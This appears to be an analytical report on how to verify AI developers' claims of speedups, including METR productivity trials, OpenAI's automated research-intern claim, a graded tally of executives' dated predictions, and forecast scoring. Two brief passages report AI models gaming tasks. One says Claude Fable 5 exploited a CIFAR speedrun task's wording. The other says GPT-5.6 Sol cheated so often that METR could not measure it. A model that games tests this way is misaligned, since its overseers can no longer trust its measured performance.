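Claims that AI speeds up work are harder to check than proofs, because nobody can observe how long the same job would have taken without AI. Developers usually support these claims with one of three kinds of measure. Measures of use count how much AI people run, such as hours of agent time. Measures of output count finished work, or the time people need to finish it. Measures of value assess whether the work was useful, for example whether it led to a better model. The share of code that AI writes, the subject of a well-known forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a measure of use. Outside evidence suggests that output and value have grown much less than use, and less than workers report.

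### METR's trial of 2025

Early experiments seemed to show very large gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers built a simple web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that Copilot produced a 56% speedup, but they object that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

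A trial run at METR used real programming work. Sixteen programmers listed tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

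The trial measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. The table compares people's expectations with the result and also includes a second METR experiment from late 2025.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
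| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured, late 2025, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, late 2025, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

In early 2025, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while the programmers believed it had taken about 80. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

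The trial also shows that a measure of output can mislead. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Some of that may have been useful extra work, but a company that counted lines of code would have reported a large productivity gain even though AI slowed the programmers down.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these conditions are unusual, and the researchers warned that AI might well save time on small or unfamiliar projects.

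The models in the trial are now so old that the 19% slowdown is almost useless for estimating how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would affect the same people's speed. The gap between participants' beliefs and their measured speed is probably less outdated, because it concerns how people judge their own work. It is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own speedup.

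### Why the next trial was less reliable

METR began its second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The estimates moved towards a speedup, but both intervals in the table include zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some programmers refused to take part in METR's experiment, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which probably makes the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long any one task took.

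*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. This reanalysis uses some assumptions that favor high speedups, to see how much selection might matter. Even 25% is far below what some programmers report, though these estimates are for 2025 tools.

Some people turned down paid work rather than do it without AI, which suggests that they value the tools. But they may value them for making work easier rather than faster, and the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

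The Remote Labor Index, another outside test, measures whether AI can complete entire freelance projects without help in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose more than sixfold, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led. Models still fail most of these projects, so the index gives little support to sweeping claims about professional work.

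### Twelve times faster or twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than any trial has measured. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

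METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its own estimate, working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and seeing data on computing and unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

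A twelvefold gain for individuals could mean a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, which is a speedup of only about 1.8 times. So the staff's estimate, even if correct, doesn't measure how much faster the company is progressing.

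In August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup.

METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

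METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle how much AI has sped up Anthropic's R&D. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

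### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI made a more specific claim on 6 September 2026, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had met a goal set by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October 2025. The goal was to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. *Research acceleration* defines an automated research intern as a system that handles well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including ones that would take a skilled person a few days.

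The post's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor at OpenAI's research organization in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. A researcher who ran four agents for a little over six hours would reach it, even if the agents produced nothing useful.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) correctly explained that the figure measures running time and doesn't establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity.

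OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but acknowledged that its computing supply had grown significantly as well. It reported that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. However, agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

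An AI system sorted the tasks into successes and failures, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks with 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes, the reported success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

In the post, OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what agents do.

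OpenAI set the goal, defined it, chose the measurements and decided that it had met the goal. It published the definition in the same post as the verdict, without specifying how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. The post discusses success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours, although the definition includes tasks that take days.

*Research acceleration* (2026), an update OpenAI published under the same main title on 18 November, reports how often agents succeeded without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a three-day job consisted of four independent six-hour parts, each with a 35% chance of success, an unaided agent would finish the job 1.5% of the time. The true rate should be higher because agents can retry and the parts aren't independent, but the calculation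 still shows how much OpenAI's definition depends on the words "under human direction".

OpenAI's claim is probably true if it means only that the system sometimes completes a several-day job with a researcher correcting it along the way. If it means that the system can usually do such a job once someone has explained it, OpenAI's own numbers make the claim doubtful.

Some of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing different tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers switched from assigning equal numbers of each to assigning four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI warned about this effect, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus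 agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Naam used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

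OpenAI has published one figure that comes closer to measuring value. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By contrast, agent time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. The comparison is partly unfair, because the periods differ and research done in October may not improve a released model for months. Because of this delay, METR (2026) calls this kind of measure "intrinsically a lagging metric".

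### Outside tests of AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a harder skill, open-ended research, with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

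The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since nine of the 11 who answered a survey question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Most of the failures were errors of judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

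Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced similar failures, so the choice of model or harness probably wasn't the main problem.

The rejections don't refute OpenAI's claim, because the shadow evaluations required more than an intern has to do. The agents had to decide what evidence would answer an open question, whereas OpenAI's intern gets a well-defined task and a person to direct it. The successful engineering gives the claim some support. The rejections are more relevant to OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the models tested are already several months old.

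Tests with a fixed goal and a clear score are closer to OpenAI's definition, and agents have done much better on them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had an agent search for the best data mix for training a small model that handles text and images. The agent used 11,000 hours of chip time and raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company had used over 200,000 hours on the experiments behind its own mix.

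*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Fable 5 beat the speed record for training a small image-recognition network, but also that it exploited the wording of the task in ways that defeated the task's purpose.

Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes newer models. In one task, an agent has 24 hours to write a program that compresses a text as much as possible. Claude Fable 5.2 compressed it to 1.2505 bits per byte, less than 1% worse than the human reference of 1.2435, for $443. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 1.3748 for $113. These results make it plausible that current models can do the work an intern does under direction, but researchers' everyday requests rarely have such a precise measure of success.

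Individual success stories are weaker evidence, partly because companies have little reason to publicize projects that failed. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the late-stage training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the work as autonomous. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention it.

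### What would confirm the intern claim

An outside evaluator would first need to set a pass mark that OpenAI could not change later, such as completing 70% of two-day tasks with no more than one hour of human help, and then draw tasks at random from researchers' real requests, including the ones agents failed or abandoned. A sample of 200 would be enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about seven points. Specialists should grade the work without knowing whether a person or an agent did it, and the evaluator should count the time people spent on instructions and corrections.

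To find out whether the intern also speeds up research, OpenAI would have to assign some tasks at random to researchers working without agents. METR struggled with this because its volunteers could refuse or hold back tasks. An employer could avoid much of that problem by making the trial part of the job, though it would lose some research time.

The evaluator would also need the right to publish an unfavorable result. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report on Anthropic's research. Some secrecy is reasonable when the evidence includes unreleased methods, but publishing a success rate, the number of tasks and the amount of human help would reveal very little about how OpenAI trains its models.

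## Predictions with dates

Senior people at AI developers have made at least 18 public predictions with deadlines that passed by early December 2026. Eleven were clear enough to grade. Six of these came true on time, two came true late and three failed. The other seven were too vague or hedged to grade, or depended on facts that only the developer knows.

### Rules for the tally

The tally includes a prediction if it meets four conditions:

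- An executive, founder or senior researcher at an AI developer made it in public, or the developer published it.
- It was about the release of a model, what AI would be able to do, or how much work AI would do.
- The deadline was at least two weeks away. This leaves out promises such as OpenAI's to offer GPT-6 Astra "over the coming days".
- The deadline passed by 5 December 2026. If the forecast gave a range, the latest date counts.

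The last condition excludes predictions that came true early. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and AI has already gone far beyond that. Elon Musk said the same year that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", and that deadline is still a few weeks away. Counting early successes before the other predictions reach their deadlines would make the success rate too high.

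Plans a developer never announced don't count either. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, to June and then to the fall or later, but that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

Most of the capability forecasts come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of an annual series on the forum LessWrong. Taylor calls it a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. A reader of an earlier edition, *2023 in AI predictions*, had objected that it contained few forecasts of slow progress. The list can still give a rough success rate, because Taylor chooses predictions before knowing how they will turn out. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects only failures, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong, including Musk, who made six of its 44 predictions.

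Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, contributes no cases because his deadlines are too far away. In 2025 he put AGI three to five years off and said AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Chinese developers contribute none either, because Taylor's collection has no forecasts from their executives. They may make few, or an English-language list may not include them.

### Eighteen predictions

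| Who | Prediction | Made | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI could converse for an hour like a well-educated person | Aug 2023 | Aug 2026 | Unclear |
| Musk (xAI) | AI can write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology | Nov 2023 | Nov 2026 | Unclear |
| Musk (xAI) | The next Grok finishes training | Apr 2024 | May 2024 | Unclear |
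| Musk (xAI) | AI is smarter than any one human | Apr 2024 | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Murati (OpenAI) | AI has PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks | June 2024 | June 2026 | Met |
| Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.5 Haiku | June 2024 | Dec 2024 | Met |
| Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024 | Dec 2024 | Missed |
| Musk (xAI) | Release of Grok 3 | Summer 2024 | Dec 2024 | Met late |
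| Altman (OpenAI) | AI agents may join the workforce | Jan 2025 | Dec 2025 | Unclear |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI writes 90% of code | Mar 2025 | Sept 2025 | Met late |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI may write essentially all code | Mar 2025 | Mar 2026 | Unclear |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | AI writes most of the code for some of Meta's internal projects | Apr 2025 | Oct 2026 | Unclear |
| xAI | Release of a coding model | July 2025 | Aug 2025 | Met |
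| xAI | Release of a multimodal agent | July 2025 | Sept 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | Release of a video model | July 2025 | Oct 2025 | Met |
| Musk (xAI) | Release of Grok 5 | Aug 2025 | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Schrittwieser (Anthropic) | AI works on its own for a full eight-hour day | Sept 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met |
| Altman (OpenAI) | OpenAI has an automated research intern | Oct 2025 | Sept 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own grading |

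The strict success rate, which counts only predictions that came true on time, is six of 11, or 55%. The lenient rate, which also counts late ones, is eight of 11, or 73%. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% interval for the strict rate would run from 28% to 79%. Depending on how many of the seven unclear predictions came true on time, the strict rate for all 18 could be from 33% to 72%.

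In this tally, developers were no better at predicting their own releases, which they control, than at predicting what AI would be able to do. They kept three of six gradable release promises on time, and three of five gradable capability forecasts came true on time.

In June 2024, Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus for "later this year". Haiku was out by early November, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Expands AI with 'Computer Use'* (2024). Jiang (2025) reported in *Did Grok 3 also get delayed?* that Anthropic had cancelled 3.5 Opus. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Someone who only wanted a better Opus might count that as a promise kept five months late, which would raise the lenient rate to 82%.

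Musk's main release dates have been unreliable. He promised Grok 3 for 2024 (The Independent, *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*), but xAI unveiled it on 17 February 2025, about seven weeks late (The Star, *Musk launches ‘scary smart’ AI chatbot*, 2025). He also promised that Grok 5 would be "out before the end of this year", meaning 2025 (Deccan Chronicle, *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5*). R&D World later reported a delay and a rumored release in early 2026. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, but not Grok 5 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In November 2026, Musk said Grok 5 should surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). If it comes out then, it will be more than a year late.

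xAI did better with smaller products. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) lists the three promises that Musk and his team made at the launch of Grok 4. The company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August and a new version of its video generator, Grok Imagine, in October. In September it released Grok 4 Fast, which can read images and use tools, but it isn't clear whether this was the promised multimodal agent. Counting these products, Musk and xAI met two of their five gradable deadlines. Everyone else met four of six.

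Two of the successful capability forecasts were fairly easy to meet. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted that AI would reach PhD level only on some tasks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, where people with doctorates average about 65%, according to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks AI forecasts. The site also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's measure of task length in early 2026. That supports the forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, but METR's measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. An employer who wanted a reliable day's work might have judged that the forecast failed.

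### Amodei's forecast about AI-written code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in 12 months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that people often misquote the second statement as a firm prediction.

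Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant code everywhere, the forecast clearly failed. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) gives much lower figures for the rest of the industry. Microsoft had put its share at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce had given a similar number. A study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of these figures were already old by September 2025, but the true share is very unlikely to have tripled by then.

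On the narrow reading, Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In September 2025 he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of it. The next month he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's head, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

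Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into shared projects. He thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company's overall share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that people run once and throw away, but he argued that most people wouldn't take the forecast to include those.

His estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. But Anthropic's later statements also suggest that the company as a whole had not reached 90% by October. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads its coding product Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A spokesperson told Nolan the figure was between 70% and 90%, and Fortune (2026) repeated that range in February. Cherny's figure may describe his own team better than the whole company. In June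 he said Claude Code was writing all of its own code and he hadn't written any by hand for about eight months, according to Fortune (2026).

If Cherny's figure was right, the forecast came true at Anthropic no more than about four months late, though it took longer if the spokesperson's figure was right. Greenblatt had expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after the original statement, between December 2025 and June 2026. Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date, so the forecast counts as met late in the tally. On the broad reading, it would count as missed, which would lower the lenient rate from 73% to 64%.

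Even the broad reading may have come true eventually. The blogger John Gruber had set a reminder to revisit the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. Instead, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines, though he had no measurements. He attributed this to people using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds another 900, AI's share is 90% even though it hasn't replaced any of their work.

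This is also why the share of AI-written code is a poor measure of productivity. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader would have been surprised if they were less than four times as productive, because engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge.

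Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's "absolutely true" remark than by the missed date. Amodei qualified it almost immediately but didn't clearly retract it, and journalists reported the 90% figure as fact. Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve less trust than precise figures in Anthropic's official documents. That seems fair, especially when Amodei is judging whether his own forecast came true.

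### Scoring a forecast

Unlike grades such as "missed", a logarithmic score reflects how confident a forecaster was. The score is log2(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, for someone who was certain and right, and the score falls quickly for people who were confident and wrong.

Amodei gave no probability, but Greenblatt inferred one. A forecast of three to six months suggests a best guess of about 4.5 months, and that in turn suggests roughly a 65% chance within six. Suppose another forecaster had given it 25%. It didn't happen in time, so the first forecaster had given 35% to the actual outcome and the second had given 75%:

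log2(0.75) − log2(0.35) = log2(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits.

The second forecaster gains 1.1 bits on the first. A bit is a factor of two, so 1.1 bits means the second forecaster gave the actual outcome about 2.1 times as much probability. If AI had reached 90% in time, the first forecaster would have gained log2(0.65 / 0.25), or about 1.4 bits. One forecast is therefore fairly weak evidence of who is better, but the bits add up over many forecasts.

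The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 65% chance has an expected score of −0.93 if they say so. If they say 90% to sound more impressive, their expected score falls to −1.26, because they would lose 3.3 bits in the 35% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

With a single deadline, a prediction that is slightly too early scores as badly as one that is completely wrong. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI engineer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor graded this as false. Someone who had given it 5% would have scored about 1.2 bits better than McLau, yet an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem nine months after his deadline.

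Asking for probabilities at several dates fixes much of this. Suppose the first forecaster in the Amodei example had given a 65% chance by six months and 95% by 18 months, and the second had given 25% and 60%. The event seems to have happened between those dates. The first forecaster gave that period 30% and the second gave it 35%, so the second forecaster's advantage shrinks from 1.1 bits to about 0.2.

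### Predictions that nobody can grade

The term "AGI" is the most common reason a prediction can't be graded, because people use it for very different things. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk predicted in an April 2024 interview that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year* (Otago Daily Times) quotes another passage from the interview, in which Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years". The two passages allow deadlines four months apart, and Musk doesn't specify in either what the AI has to be smarter at.

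The prediction is true even of a pocket calculator if AI only has to be smarter at one thing, but a small weakness is enough to make it false if AI has to be smarter at everything. Taylor graded it "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make such forecasts hard to judge. It is a miss in the tally because AI's weaknesses in late 2025 weren't small. The best AI system on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects.

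Musk's forecast of November 2023 is even harder to grade. He listed a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, new physics and new technology, joined by "or", but didn't make clear whether one would be enough. In October 2026 an AI model found a method for 3-SAT that is arguably a new technology, so on a generous reading his forecast came true a month before the deadline. But there is no agreed test for whether a novel is as good as Rowling's.

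A precise definition solves this problem even if it is unusual. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but he defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, so Taylor could grade the prediction as false. The journalist Kevin Roose instead predicted that an AI company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Whether a company has made that claim is much easier to settle than whether the claim is true. OpenAI's executives came close to making it in September 2026, when they said that GPT-6 Astra could mark the arrival of AGI.

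Hedges can also make a prediction impossible to grade. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman as writing in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A statement that something may happen can't turn out false, so counting it only when the event happens would give forecasters credit without any risk. The tally therefore grades such statements as unclear whatever the outcome. Altman also didn't say how large a change would count as material.

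Other predictions are clear but can only be checked with private information. Musk expected the next version of Grok to finish training by May 2024. xAI released Grok 2 that August, but only the company knows when training ended. Zuckerberg's forecast was about code inside Meta, which outsiders can't count. It may well have come true, given what happened at Anthropic.

Nobody has a record of getting long-range AGI forecasts right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell which experts are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It also describes a pattern in which people put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast, though the evidence comes from a small data set.

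### How outside forecasters did

Outsiders also get dates and sizes wrong, sometimes by expecting too little. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most worked in AI and were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

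| Question | Value when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
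| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were seven points too high. Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks explained the gap, but OpenAI's later audit found enough faulty tests to suggest that they had a large effect.

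The forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion a year. But even if the forecasters had known this and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

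The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' logarithmic scores add up to −3.1 bits, slightly worse than the −3 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, and the answers depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

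People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later. A good record on one-year benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, has a longer record. It publishes about ten predictions a year, leaves the wording unchanged and grades them the following year. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a strict success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The developers in the tally would score 64% with half credit for predictions that came true late, but 11 cases are too few for the difference to mean anything. The two sets also differ in difficulty, because the State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events,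 while developers often predict their own next product.

The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct ones, they scored highest on companies' products and behavior (75%) and lowest on investment and geopolitics (both 38%). Like Amodei, they were often right about the direction but too early. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls.

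### When progress beat the forecasts

Forecasts about AI have also been too cautious, including some by people who expected rapid progress. OpenAI had a commercial reason to exaggerate, yet it predicted that systems would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". Its models disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and settled the Navier–Stokes problem that September, both at least 15 months before 2028.

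In 2023, Taylor expected that by mid-2025 AI would still fail at some word puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing a 20-word sequence with specified repetitions. Taylor later graded this prediction false and attributed the error to underestimating reasoning models.

In January 2026, Cotra expected AI to reach a task length of about 24 hours on METR's measure by the end of the year, according to the AI Prophecy Index. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The new forecast may be impossible to grade, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't measure it reliably.

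## How to weigh a new claim

A reader can estimate how likely outside checks are to confirm a new claim by starting with the base rate, the share of similar past claims that such checks confirmed. The reader can then adjust that rate for whatever sets the new claim apart, such as precise wording or a named outside tester. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

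The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% means odds of 3, because 75/25 = 3. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one: 3/4 = 75%. Bayes' rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American deaths in 2000 as an example. A randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died but only 5.6% of those who survived, a ratio of about 10. Learning that someone was that old multiplies the odds of death by about 10, which raises the probability to 8.2%. Despite the strong evidence, the probability is still low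 because the base rate was so low.

The same calculation works for company claims, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose outsiders checked 100 past claims and confirmed 75, so the starting odds are 3 to 1. Of the 75 confirmed claims, 45 (60%) named an outside tester. Of the 25 failed claims, 5 (20%) did. Naming a tester has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, which raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability to 90%. Counting gives the same answer, since 50 claims named a tester and 45 of those were confirmed.

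If a developer would call its new model its best ever whether or not that were true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of about one and shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model.

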